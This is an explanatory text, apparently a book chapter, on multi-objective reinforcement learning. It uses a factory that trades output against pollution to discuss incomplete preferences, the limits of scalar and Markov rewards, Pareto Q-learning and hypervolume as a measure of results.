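| Full production | 1 | −1 |
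| Full production with output of 10.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Cleaner process | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Full production is better than a shutdown at a price of 0.9 and worse at 1.1, so the owners have no preference between them. They are not indifferent either, by the small-improvement argument. If they were, any improvement to full production would make them prefer it, but with an extra half-unit of output it is still worse than a shutdown at 1.1. With output above 11, full production is better than a shutdown at every price in the range. The cleaner process is worse than both other plans at either price, so the owners have no reason to choose it as a compromise just because they can't rank the other two.

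McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested representing incomplete preferences by one vector-valued function. If U contains a finite number of functions, their values form a vector, and the owners prefer one plan to another exactly when the first Pareto-dominates the second on that vector. Each entry in the table is a complete way of trading output against pollution, so the entries don't have to be separate harms. If the entries were output and pollution themselves, the owners would have no view about any trade between them, and none of the three original plans would rank above another. The owners can rank more pairs of plans as the range of acceptable prices narrows, and they can rank every pair once only one price remains.

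### A gamble whose outcomes nobody prefers

Representing preferences by a set of utilities has an odd consequence when chance is involved. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who would like more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer has no preference between keeping what they have and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what they have and trading two apples for four oranges. The consumer is then offered a coin toss that decides which trade takes place. On average the toss yields one extra apple and one extra orange, so every utility function that adds up apples and oranges at some positive rate gives the gamble a higher expected utility than declining it, even though the consumer prefers neither trade to keeping what they have.

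Lederman thinks nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless they prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and constructs a consistent theory that keeps the principle and weakens independence.

The same thing can happen to an agent with a vector reward, because a value vector contains the average return for each objective. Suppose a new process has an even chance of raising output by 4 units and pollution by 2, or lowering output by 2 units and pollution by 4. On average, output rises by 1 and pollution falls by 1, so the new process Pareto-dominates the old one, even though the river gets dirtier half the time. Owners who had no preference between the old process and either outcome might reasonably object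 to a controller that was certain the gamble was better. Keeping output and pollution separate doesn't prevent this, because the vector still averages each of them over both outcomes.

### Whether choices reveal a price

The usual defence of completeness is that "people, in the end, make choices" (*Constructive Decision Theory*, 2009). The owners may say they can't compare output with pollution, but they still approve a plan every Monday. If they run the factory at full production when they could have shut it down, they have accepted 10 units of pollution for 10 units of output, and an economist can infer that they weigh a unit of pollution no more heavily than a unit of output.

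This correctly describes what the owners did, but a single choice gives only an upper limit on their price, and it may not reflect a stable view. If they shut the factory down the following week, their price now seems to be at least 1. The two choices are consistent if the owners are indifferent at a price of exactly 1, but an extra half-unit of output should then make them choose full production every time. If they still sometimes shut down, they aren't indifferent and had no single price.

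Real choices are often unstable in this way. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that, if choices express preferences, completeness implies that people's choices don't change over time or in response to irrelevant details. Experimental psychologists have found that they do change, partly at random and partly in systematic response to how the options are presented. The argument from choice establishes that an agent can't avoid making trade-offs, but not that those trade-offs match anything its owners believe.

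### Switching into a sure loss

The more serious argument for a single scale is that an agent with incomplete preferences may harm itself by its own standards. Suppose the controller has scheduled full production, and the owners' preferences are those in the table. On Sunday it considers a shutdown. Neither plan is better, so it may switch, and it does, letting the furnaces cool. On Monday it considers switching back, but with cold furnaces full production would yield only 9.5 units of output. That plan is worth 0.5 at a pollution price of 0.9 and −1.5 at a price of 1.1, so it ranks neither above nor below a shutdown, and the controller may switch again. If it does, it ends up with the same 10 units of pollution and half a unit less output than if it had kept its original plan. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *money pump*, because someone could charge the agent for each switch.

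*Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory, argues that the money pump for completeness is compelling. But the controller's preferences permit the two switches without requiring them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore distinguishes two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It meets the stricter standard of being *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The controller is unexploitable here but may not be opportunistic.

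The controller could avoid the loss by switching only to a plan that is strictly better than its current one. It would then never leave full production for a shutdown, because a shutdown is not strictly better. But it would also refuse a short shutdown that let engineers service the machines and raise full production to 10.5 units, so it would never get the extra half-unit. It can solve this problem by comparing whole sequences of actions before it starts, if it can foresee what each one leads to.

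A second way is to remember past options. The controller could follow the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I have already turned down". On Monday it would recall that it had turned down full production with an output of 10, so it would refuse the same plan with an output of 9.5. The money pump works only if earlier options don't affect later choices. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for completeness rests on an assumption that is probably false. If a rule with a memory avoids the loss, completeness isn't needed to avoid it.

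Philosophers have defended similar behaviour in people. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that someone who keeps switching between law and music hasn't really chosen either, since a successful career requires commitment. Broome allows people to change their minds, even if it leaves them worse off, as long as they disown the earlier decision. He is puzzled by someone who endorses both decisions at once. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason to stick with one by committing to it. These replies are more persuasive for careers than for a factory, which gains nothing from a commitment to full production.

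A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that, after its first choice, such an agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. This is partly right, because once the controller has turned down full production, its memory rules out worse versions of that plan, much as a fixed price would. But a controller with a fixed price of 0.9 would always choose full production, while one with a memory might choose either plan, depending on which it happened to consider first. Whether a river gets 10 units of pollution or none could then depend on that order, which is a poor basis for the decision.

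The sure-loss argument also doesn't determine which price the agent should use. A controller with a price of 0.9 stays at full production, one with a price of 1.1 stays shut down, and neither loses anything by switching. A controller that puts no price on pollution is just as safe from money pumps, but it runs the factory at full production every week, so consistency alone doesn't protect the people downstream.

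### Choosing when the options can't be ranked

Incommensurability is a reason to keep output and pollution as separate figures. A controller that receives only a total, calculated at a price of 0.9, can't detect that the ranking of full production and a shutdown reverses at another price its owners also accept. With separate figures, it can compare the plans at both prices, rule out the cleaner process, and tell the owners that it has no basis for choosing between the other two.

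An agent that can't rank its best options still needs a rule for choosing among them. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimizing*, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from *maximizing*, which means choosing one that no other option beats. When the best options can't be ranked, no option qualifies for an optimizer, but a maximizer may take any of them. Bradley gives the example of a traveller who can't rank a scuba holiday against a safari. If each is also available with an extra $50, the traveller should take the money but may choose either holiday. This rule is sensible for a traveller, who bears the consequences of either choice, but in the factory it permits both the dirtiest plan and the cleanest one.

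A scalar reward can follow that rule too. If a controller maximizes output minus 0.95 times pollution, it chooses full production, which no other plan beats at every weight on pollution the owners accept. This choice is as permissible as one made by a controller with a vector, but the scalar reward doesn't show that the owners could just as well have chosen a shutdown.

Designers who doubt that values have a common scale usually combine them anyway. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, write that no precise conversion rate between moral values can be determined. They then transform each objective's score with a function that magnifies losses, and add the results. With one of their functions, a gain of 10 on one objective cancels a loss of about 1.2 on another. This is still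 a conversion rate, though it may be a cautious one and it changes with the size of the loss.

The alternative is to let people choose. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn a range of policies and let those affected choose between them by consultation or vote, but warn that this would be slow and have the usual problems of voting systems. It would at least include the people downstream, whose views the owners' range of prices may not reflect. The controller needs a default in case nobody has decided by Monday morning. Shutting down until someone answers would protect the river but lose a week's output, while continuing last week's plan could mean another 10 units of pollution.

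## What a weighted sum of rewards cannot express

The cleaner process is Pareto-optimal, but no price on pollution makes it the factory's best plan. This is a problem when the owners want that process, as they did when they limited pollution to 6 units a week. Researchers disagree about whether cases like this are a good reason to give agents more than one reward.

### The dispute over scalar reward

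*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent could acquire most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence by maximizing reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only minimizes its hunger still has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead any squirrels that might steal them. AlphaZero, a program rewarded only for winning, learned how to open a game of Go and how to balance attack against defence without a separate objective for either. Silver and colleagues would rather study one general problem than many special ones, because solving it also solves the special cases. They count learning with several objectives as a special case, and write that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

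Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* claims that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. An agent could develop those abilities by maximizing a scalar reward even if some goals can't be expressed as one, so a counterexample to the reward hypothesis doesn't refute the paper.

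Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted sum limits which policies an agent can find, and that no scalar can represent certain preferences. They add that an agent that has learned about output and pollution separately can adjust almost immediately when the weight on pollution changes, whereas an agent that has observed only their weighted total has to learn again. They also argue that vector methods are more general, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Any method that works for vectors therefore works for scalars, but the reverse may not hold.

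Neither argument about generality settles much. Silver and colleagues assume that problems with several objectives are special cases of the scalar problem, which is the point in dispute. Vamplew and colleagues are right that software for vector rewards can handle a scalar reward as a vector with one component, but that doesn't show that anyone needs more than one component.

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and they find no single signal in the brain that could represent them all. But they describe evolution as optimizing only reproduction, and they accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal ones in the same way. This concession supports Silver and colleagues' claim about abilities, but it is less reassuring about harm, because the designer wouldn't choose the internal rewards.

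Vamplew and colleagues' other main argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might learn to make tools, persuade people to help and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. That danger comes from what the reward leaves out, so the example supports including harms in the objective but doesn't show that they need to be kept in a vector.

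The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, accept that the utility a user gets from a policy is a scalar. They argue for more use of vectors because nobody may be able to specify that utility when the agent has to learn. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a transport system that has to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. The planners can't recompute a complex timetable every morning, so they need a set of plans to choose from once they know the price.

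### Why no weights select the cleaner process

Let w₁ be the weight on output and w₂ the weight on avoiding pollution. Neither is negative, and at least one is positive. The three plans then score:

- Full production: 10w₁ − 10w₂
- Cleaner process: 4w₁ − 5w₂
- Shutdown: 0

The cleaner process scores at least as high as full production only if 5w₂ ≥ 6w₁, and at least as high as a shutdown only if 4w₁ ≥ 5w₂. Together these require 4w₁ ≥ 6w₁, which is possible only if w₁ is zero. The second condition then makes w₂ zero too, which contradicts the requirement that at least one weight be positive. So no allowed pair of weights makes the cleaner process the best plan, or even tied for best.

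Negative weights would select the cleaner process. With both weights at −1, it scores 1 and the other plans score 0. But these weights penalize output and reward pollution, so a controller using them would choose a wasteful version of the cleaner process that emitted 7 units instead of 5.

The point halfway between full production and a shutdown has output 5 and pollution 5, which is one more unit of output than the cleaner process for the same pollution. Its score is the average of the scores at the two ends, so at least one end must score at least as high as the halfway point. The cleaner process therefore can't score higher than both full production and a shutdown, whatever the weights.

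On a graph of output against cleanliness, the cleaner process lies below the straight line joining the other two plans, in what researchers call a *concave region* of the Pareto front. Weighted sums can find only the policies that are best for some set of weights, which researchers call the *convex hull*. If engineers raised the cleaner process's output from 4 to 6, the process would lie above the line, and it would be the best plan at any price between 0.8 and 1.2.

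Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company with the same problem. It can mine a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a third site with a little of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients. But if that site has too little of each mineral, no pair of prices will make it the most valuable.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, extended this point to learning agents. They introduced three benchmark tasks with known Pareto fronts, so that researchers could compare a learner's policies with the Pareto-optimal ones. They concluded that scalarization is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies, and recommended designing learners to approximate the whole front. Later researchers often used a benchmark in which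 a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it reaches, and learners with a weighted sum again found only a restricted set of policies. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, still report that scalarization functions often approximate the front poorly.

The policies that a learner cannot find by maximizing a weighted sum of rewards are not necessarily the least harmful ones. In the factory example, the plan that pollutes least is to shut down, and the learner can easily find it this way.

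### Mixing two plans

The limitation concerns deterministic policies, which involve no random choice. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* states that weighted sums miss such policies in concave regions. A controller that may choose randomly between the other processes can do better on average than the cleaner one.

Suppose the controller runs full production with 45% probability each week and otherwise shuts down. Average output is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, and average pollution is also 4.5. The cleaner process yields an output of 4 and pollution of 5, so the mixture is better on both counts. Any probability between 40% and 50% also beats the cleaner process on both.

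Roijers and colleagues show that for every policy in a dent, some random mixture of policies from the convex hull does at least as well on average on every objective. They conclude that designers need the rest of the Pareto front only if random mixtures are ruled out and the designers' utility isn't a weighted sum.

The argument also works without the coin. If the factory alternates between a week of full production and a week of shutdown, it produces 10 units of output and 10 of pollution every two weeks. The cleaner process would produce 8 units of output and the same amount of pollution in that time.

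This is a strong reply to the complaint about missing policies, but a weighted sum doesn't choose the mixture by itself. At a weight of exactly 1, full production, a shutdown and every mixture of the two score 0. At any other weight, either full production or a shutdown scores highest. The scalar reward identifies the two plans to mix, but the owners still have to decide on 45%.

### The average outcome and the average utility

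The mixture averages 4.5 units of pollution a week, but the river gets either 10 units or none in any given week. If fish die whenever pollution exceeds 6 units in a week, the mixture kills fish in 45% of weeks, and the cleaner process never does. Roijers and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

Whether the mixture is better depends on when the owners apply their utility function u to the vector of returns R. They can use one of two criteria:

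- *Utility of the average outcome*, u(E[R]): average each objective first, then judge the result.
- *Average utility of the outcomes*, E[u(R)]: judge each outcome first, then average the judgements.

Hayes and colleagues explain the difference with a commuter who cares about cost and comfort. The commuter might want a good balance of the two either over a year of journeys or on every journey.

Take the owners' utility to be output minus 5 for every unit of pollution above 6, the penalty that enforced their limit earlier.

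| Plan | Average output | Average pollution | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full production | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Cleaner process | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full production in 45% of weeks | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The mixture is the best plan in the table on the first criterion but worse than a shutdown on the second. No mixture can beat the best plan in it on the second criterion, because the mixture's score is an average of its plans' scores. The two criteria always agree if u is a weighted sum.

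Which criterion is right depends on the harm. Carbon dioxide accumulates for centuries, so its effect on the climate depends on the total emitted and hardly at all on how the factory spreads emissions over the weeks. But if the factory's pollution kills fish in one bad week, lower pollution in other weeks doesn't undo that harm.

The weighted sum causes the problem here, not the scalar reward. For a single weekly decision, a controller with a scalar reward chose the cleaner process under the owners' penalty. Vamplew and colleagues' objection therefore holds against the "weighted combinations" that Silver and colleagues mention, but it doesn't rule out other scalar rewards.

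### Goals that depend on the past

Harder problems arise when the controller makes many decisions and gets a reward after each. Suppose the fish survive a two-week spawning season only if total pollution stays at or below 15 units. If the factory released 10 units in the first week, it should use the cleaner process in the second, but if it released 5, it can run at full production. A controller whose state contains only the orders in hand and the height of the water can't distinguish these cases.

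Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might go through. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no scalar Markov reward can express.

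One example is a task in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. A factory could face that task if it discharged waste into one of two rivers by day and again by night, and its owners wanted it to use both rivers but didn't mind which got the daytime waste.

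If a reward made both acceptable arrangements optimal, either river would be an optimal choice both by day and by night. Using the same river both times would then also be optimal, which is what the owners wanted to prevent.

Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They ran one on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, a suitable reward existed for only some of the sets, and less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This is evidence that inexpressible tasks are common in principle, but random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so it doesn't show that designers often meet such tasks. Two of Abel's coauthors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also wrote *Reward is enough* with Silver and Sutton.

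A vector of rewards can characterize some sets of policies that a scalar reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards characterizes that set.

### Rules for combining several rewards

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a vector of rewards and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns. They show that a single Markov reward in the same environment can rank every policy in the same order only if the rule is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of those returns.

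Except in trivial cases, a scalar Markov reward cannot reproduce most of the rules that people propose for protecting against harm. These rules include ordering objectives lexicographically, judging each policy by its worst objective, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximizing one objective once another has reached a minimum.

Skalse and Abate's rules apply to averages, unlike the owners' limit, which a penalty enforced with a single number. If average pollution may be at most 6, the best policy is to run full production, which emits 10 units, 60% of the time and shut down otherwise. No reward for the weekly plan can make that mixture the only best policy, because its expected reward is an average of the rewards for full production and a shutdown, and one of those must be at least as high. This rule, which a scalar can't express, leads to more pollution than the cleaner process,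 and that pollution comes 10 units at a time.

The theorem also requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Specifying only the best policy is easier. Skalse and Abate note that some Markov reward makes any given deterministic policy optimal, as long as the policy depends only on the current state. The factory's designer could give 1 point for choosing the cleaner process and 0 for anything else. But the designer would need to know the best policy already, and full production and a shutdown would get the same score. Skalse and Abate want the whole ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish between flawed ones.

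Skalse and Abate prove two further limits. The first concerns aversion to risk, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent this. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can do so by making its total a curved function of another reward's total, at least if it has to work for every possible sequence of events and γ is 0.5 or more. A designer who knows which sequences can occur may still manage it. The second limit concerns instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", which resemble the reachability penalties for side effects. An ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments unless the instruction doesn't really depend on the environment.

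### The conditions under which a scalar is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a scalar reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent goes through, and between lotteries over histories. The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. If preferences meet them, every history h has a utility u(h), and the reward for a new event t can simply be the change in utility:

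reward = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This is a scalar, but calculating it may require the agent's entire history. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition. Putting the same event before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that event. The utility of an event t followed by a history h is then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

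Bowling and colleagues prove that a scalar Markov reward exists exactly when preferences meet all five conditions. The preferences in the spawning season example violate the fifth condition, because 10 units of pollution in the first week reverse the ranking of full production and the cleaner process in the second week.

A limit on average pollution violates independence instead. Under a limit of 6, the owners prefer the cleaner process to full production, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the factory shuts down or follows the chosen plan. The cleaner process then averages 2 for output and 2.5 for pollution, while full production averages 5 for each. Both plans are within the limit, so the owners now prefer full production. But if the toss keeps the factory open, they will wish they had chosen the cleaner process.

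This reversal is a reason to doubt that the owners want a limit on the average. A scalar reward can't express their rule, but following it means choosing a plan they would reject as soon as they saw how the coin landed.

### Why lexicographic orderings escape

A lexicographic ordering violates only continuity. Suppose the owners always prefer less pollution and consider output only to break ties. A scalar reward can reproduce this ranking for the original three plans, since any weight on pollution above 1.2 puts the shutdown first, the cleaner process second and full production last. But if engineers find a process with output 4 and pollution 0.01, a controller with a weight of 1.3 will choose it over the shutdown, which the owners prefer. A weight above 400 corrects this, but a process with the same output and even less pollution could require a higher weight.

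When pollution can take any value between 0 and 10, no function that gives each plan one number will work:

1. At each level of pollution, a plan with output 1 ranks above a plan with output 0, so its number must be higher. The gap between the two numbers contains at least one fraction.
2. Gaps for different levels of pollution can't overlap, because every plan with less pollution ranks above every plan with more.
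3. Each level of pollution would therefore need a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

Chance causes the same difficulty even with only a few outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any probability of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. For the factory, this might be permanently poisoning the farmers' groundwater. Suppose the designer gives that outcome a reward of minus one million, while full production is otherwise worth 10 and a shutdown 0. The controller will still choose full production if the risk of poisoning is below about 1 in 100,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

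Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that meet three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, but not continuity, correspond to a vector of utilities compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two entries are enough when there is one catastrophe that must be avoided above all else. The first entry is the probability of avoiding it, and the second breaks ties by the expected utility if it is avoided. Under mild conditions, the best policy needs no randomness or memory of the past, whereas a limit on averages may require random choices.

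Giving one objective strict priority over another is the clearest case of a preference that needs a vector, but few people hold preferences that strictly. Almost any way of running a factory carries some risk of disaster. A controller that put safety first would give up any amount of output to reduce that risk by one in a trillion, and would consider output only when two plans were equally risky. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when people can't trade one objective for another, which may be uncommon. They also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

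### Adding the past to the state

Most of the other examples can be fixed simply by adding the missing information to the state. For the spawning season, the designer can add the total pollution so far to the state and subtract 100 points from the reward when that total passes 15. After a week with 10 units, the state shows that only 5 remain, so the controller uses the cleaner process. The reward is again a scalar that depends only on the current state and action. For the two rivers, the state at night only needs to include which river the factory used by day. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same fix for some goals that involve risk.

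The theorems about Markov rewards don't refute the claim made by Silver and colleagues, because in their definition, what the environment sends the agent, including the reward, may depend on the whole history. The theorems do show that the designer of an ordinary learner has to decide what it should remember.

Learning gets harder when the controller has to remember more. If the factory's limit applied to a whole year, the total could be any whole number from 0 to 520, so the controller might have 521 times as many states. With ten harms, each with its own total in that range, the number of states could grow by a factor of more than 10²⁷. Roijers and colleagues warn that this growth can make the converted problem intractable, and give it as one reason to use methods designed for vectors even when the utility function is known. Many learners can generalize between similar totals, so the added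 difficulty may be much smaller in practice.

Memory doesn't help with a lexicographic ordering, because the difficulty there isn't a lack of information about the past. It also can't enforce a limit on the average over a single coin toss, because a total records only what happened, not what might have happened. Over several years of weekly decisions, however, the controller can track the average.

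## Finding the Pareto-optimal policies

The factory's owners may not know in advance how they want to trade output against pollution. An algorithm can find many policies for them to choose from after training, so they don't have to set a weight or a limit beforehand. For a single week, the owners can list the three plans. A year of weekly decisions allows more than 10²⁴ sequences of plans, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them.

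### Pareto Q-learning

Many scalar learners use *Q-learning*. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each action, the learner moves the number towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With vector rewards there may be no maximum, because one action leads to more output and another to less pollution.

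Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, solved this problem by storing a set of value vectors for each state and action. Their method, Pareto Q-learning, repeats three steps:

1. Take an action, and observe the reward vector and the new state.
2. Collect the value vectors of every action available in the new state, delete any that another vector dominates, and store the rest as ND(s, a).
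3. Update R(s, a), the average reward vector seen so far for that action.

The learner can then calculate the set of values for the action whenever it needs them:

Qset(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γND(s, a)

The symbol ⊕ means adding R(s, a) to each vector in the set. The learner stores the two parts separately because the sets change as it explores, with new vectors appearing and old ones turning out to be dominated. If it stored only the totals, it would have trouble matching each old total with the future value it came from.

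Suppose the factory runs for two weeks, both weeks count equally (γ = 1), and each value is written as (output, −pollution). Nothing follows the second week, so that week's values are (10, −10) for full production, (4, −5) for the cleaner process and (0, 0) for a shutdown. None dominates another, so the learner keeps all three and adds each to the first week's reward.

| Plan in the first week | Values over two weeks |
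|---|---|
| Full production | (20, −20), (14, −15), (10, −10) |
| Cleaner process | (14, −15), (8, −10), (4, −5) |
| Shutdown | (10, −10), (4, −5), (0, 0) |

Here (10, −10) dominates (8, −10), so the learner deletes (8, −10) and five different values remain. If it does the same for every week of a year, it ends up with only 105 values. Deleting dominated vectors early doesn't remove any points from the Pareto front, because adding the same reward to two vectors doesn't change which one dominates.

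The controller still needs a way to achieve the value its owners pick. If they pick (14, −15), it can start with full production and subtract that week's reward from the target. This leaves (4, −5), so it runs the cleaner process in the second week. If it instead chose any undominated plan each week, it might run the cleaner process twice and get (8, −10), which isn't Pareto-optimal.

But the owners might have wanted (8, −10). Running the cleaner process twice releases 5 units of pollution each week, while full production followed by a shutdown releases 10 units in one week. If fish die whenever pollution exceeds 6 units in a week, the learner has deleted the most productive plan that keeps them alive, and the owners will never see it. Chance can cause the same problem. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) describes a policy that a standard method would discard because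 its average returns are dominated, even though it is the best policy for two hypothetical decision makers. The factory's owners could add an entry that counts the weeks above 6 units, but they would have to know before training that those weeks mattered.

Van Moffaert and Nowé tested Pareto Q-learning on a benchmark in which a submarine searches for treasure, which has ten Pareto-optimal policies. A learner using weighted sums tried ten sets of weights but settled on only two policies, one reaching a treasure worth 1 after one step and the other a treasure worth 124 after 19 steps. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, but one version eventually found all ten. Van Moffaert and Nowé argued that the method converges but didn't prove it formally, and they tested it with at most three objectives.

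### Solving a series of weighted sums

The owners may not need the whole front. Hayes and colleagues define a *coverage set* as a set of policies that includes a best one for every utility function the user might have. If the owners' utility is a weighted sum, full production and a shutdown are enough for a single week, because at any price one or the other is best. A coverage set for weighted sums is called a *convex coverage set*. If the owners know only that they want more output and less pollution, and they won't choose plans at random, they need all three plans.

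A learner can build a convex coverage set by solving several scalar problems. Suppose again that engineers have raised the cleaner process's output from 4 to 6:

1. Train at a pollution price of zero, which gives full production, and at a very high price, which gives a shutdown.
2. These two plans tie at a price of 1, so train there. The improved process scores 1 and the others score 0, so add it to the set.
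3. The improved process ties with full production at a price of 0.8 and with a shutdown at 1.2. Training at those prices finds nothing better, so the set is complete.

With the original output of 4, the search would stop at the second step without finding the cleaner process, because weighted sums miss it. Each training run uses a scalar reward, so an ordinary learner can produce the whole set, as long as someone records output and pollution separately for each policy.

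In larger problems the learner rarely finds the exact optimum for each set of weights, so researchers use approximations. *C-MORL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first trains policies for a few fixed sets of weights. It then takes the policies next to the largest gaps in the Pareto front and improves one objective at a time, while keeping each of the others above a set fraction of its previous level. On a simulated hopping robot with a fixed amount of training, starting with eleven policies gave a worse front than starting with six, because each policy received less training.

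### One network for every set of weights

Another approach is to train a single neural network that takes both the state and the weights as input. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. At the start of each training episode, the learner picks weights at random. It uses them to turn the value vectors into one score, and adjusts the network to raise that score. After training, the user can enter any weights, and even change them during a task, without retraining the network.

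This saves effort because the best policies for similar weights often have much in common. A robot that has learned to walk quickly doesn't have to learn to walk again when its owner cares more about saving energy. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) also uses one network for the whole front, but the user asks for a particular outcome instead of entering weights, so the network can learn policies that weighted sums miss. But training a shared network for one set of weights can make it perform worse for another. Liu and colleagues warn that such a network may give a dominated policy for weights it wasn't trained on.

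### Measuring the front with hypervolume

Researchers most often compare these algorithms by *hypervolume*. They choose a *reference point*, usually a very bad outcome. With two objectives, they draw a rectangle from this point to the value of each policy, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. With three objectives it is a volume, and the same idea works for any number of objectives.

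Van Moffaert and Nowé recommend a pessimistic reference point, such as the worst possible value for each objective. For the factory, this is an output of 0 and pollution of 10. The cleaner process's rectangle then has an area of 4 × 5 = 20. The rectangles for full production and a shutdown have no area because each plan is the worst on one objective, so a learner that finds only the cleaner process gets the same score as one that finds all three plans. If the reference point is instead an output of −2 and pollution of 12, the cleaner process alone scores 42 and the three plans together score 64. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the measure is sensitive to this choice.

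An algorithm's hypervolume score rises when it finds policies that do better on some objective and cover a wide range of trade-offs. According to *LEMUR* (2026), hypervolume is the only common measure that always gives a higher score to a set that dominates another. But it doesn't measure how much harm the policies do. If a learner also found a plan with output 11 and pollution 11, the hypervolume would rise from 64 to 65, even though this plan pollutes more than any of the others.

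A good hypervolume score also doesn't mean that the user can control the agent. Suppose one network shuts the factory down when pollution has a high weight, and another runs it at full production under the same weight. If both produce the same three plans over the full range of weights, they have the same hypervolume. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that an agent can score well while ignoring the weights. They propose checking whether the return on each objective rises with its weight. For example, pollution should fall when the owner gives it a higher weight.

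### The cost of adding objectives

The number of trade-offs grows quickly as a designer lists more harms. If the designer tries every combination of weights that adds up to 1, in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 combinations, three need 66, and nine need 43,758. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis of tank purchases with about seventeen objectives, which would need over 5 million. Few algorithms try every combination, but *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) still describes exponential growth in the search space as a problem for most methods.

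Liu and colleagues compared six algorithms on heating a building. All six finished within the 100-hour limit with three objectives, but three of them ran out of time with nine. C-MORL had the highest hypervolume in both cases, and with nine objectives it was about 9% above the next best. Its expected running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives if the number of policies it improves stays the same. This makes nine objectives feasible, but the same number of policies may not cover a nine-dimensional front as well as a two-dimensional one.

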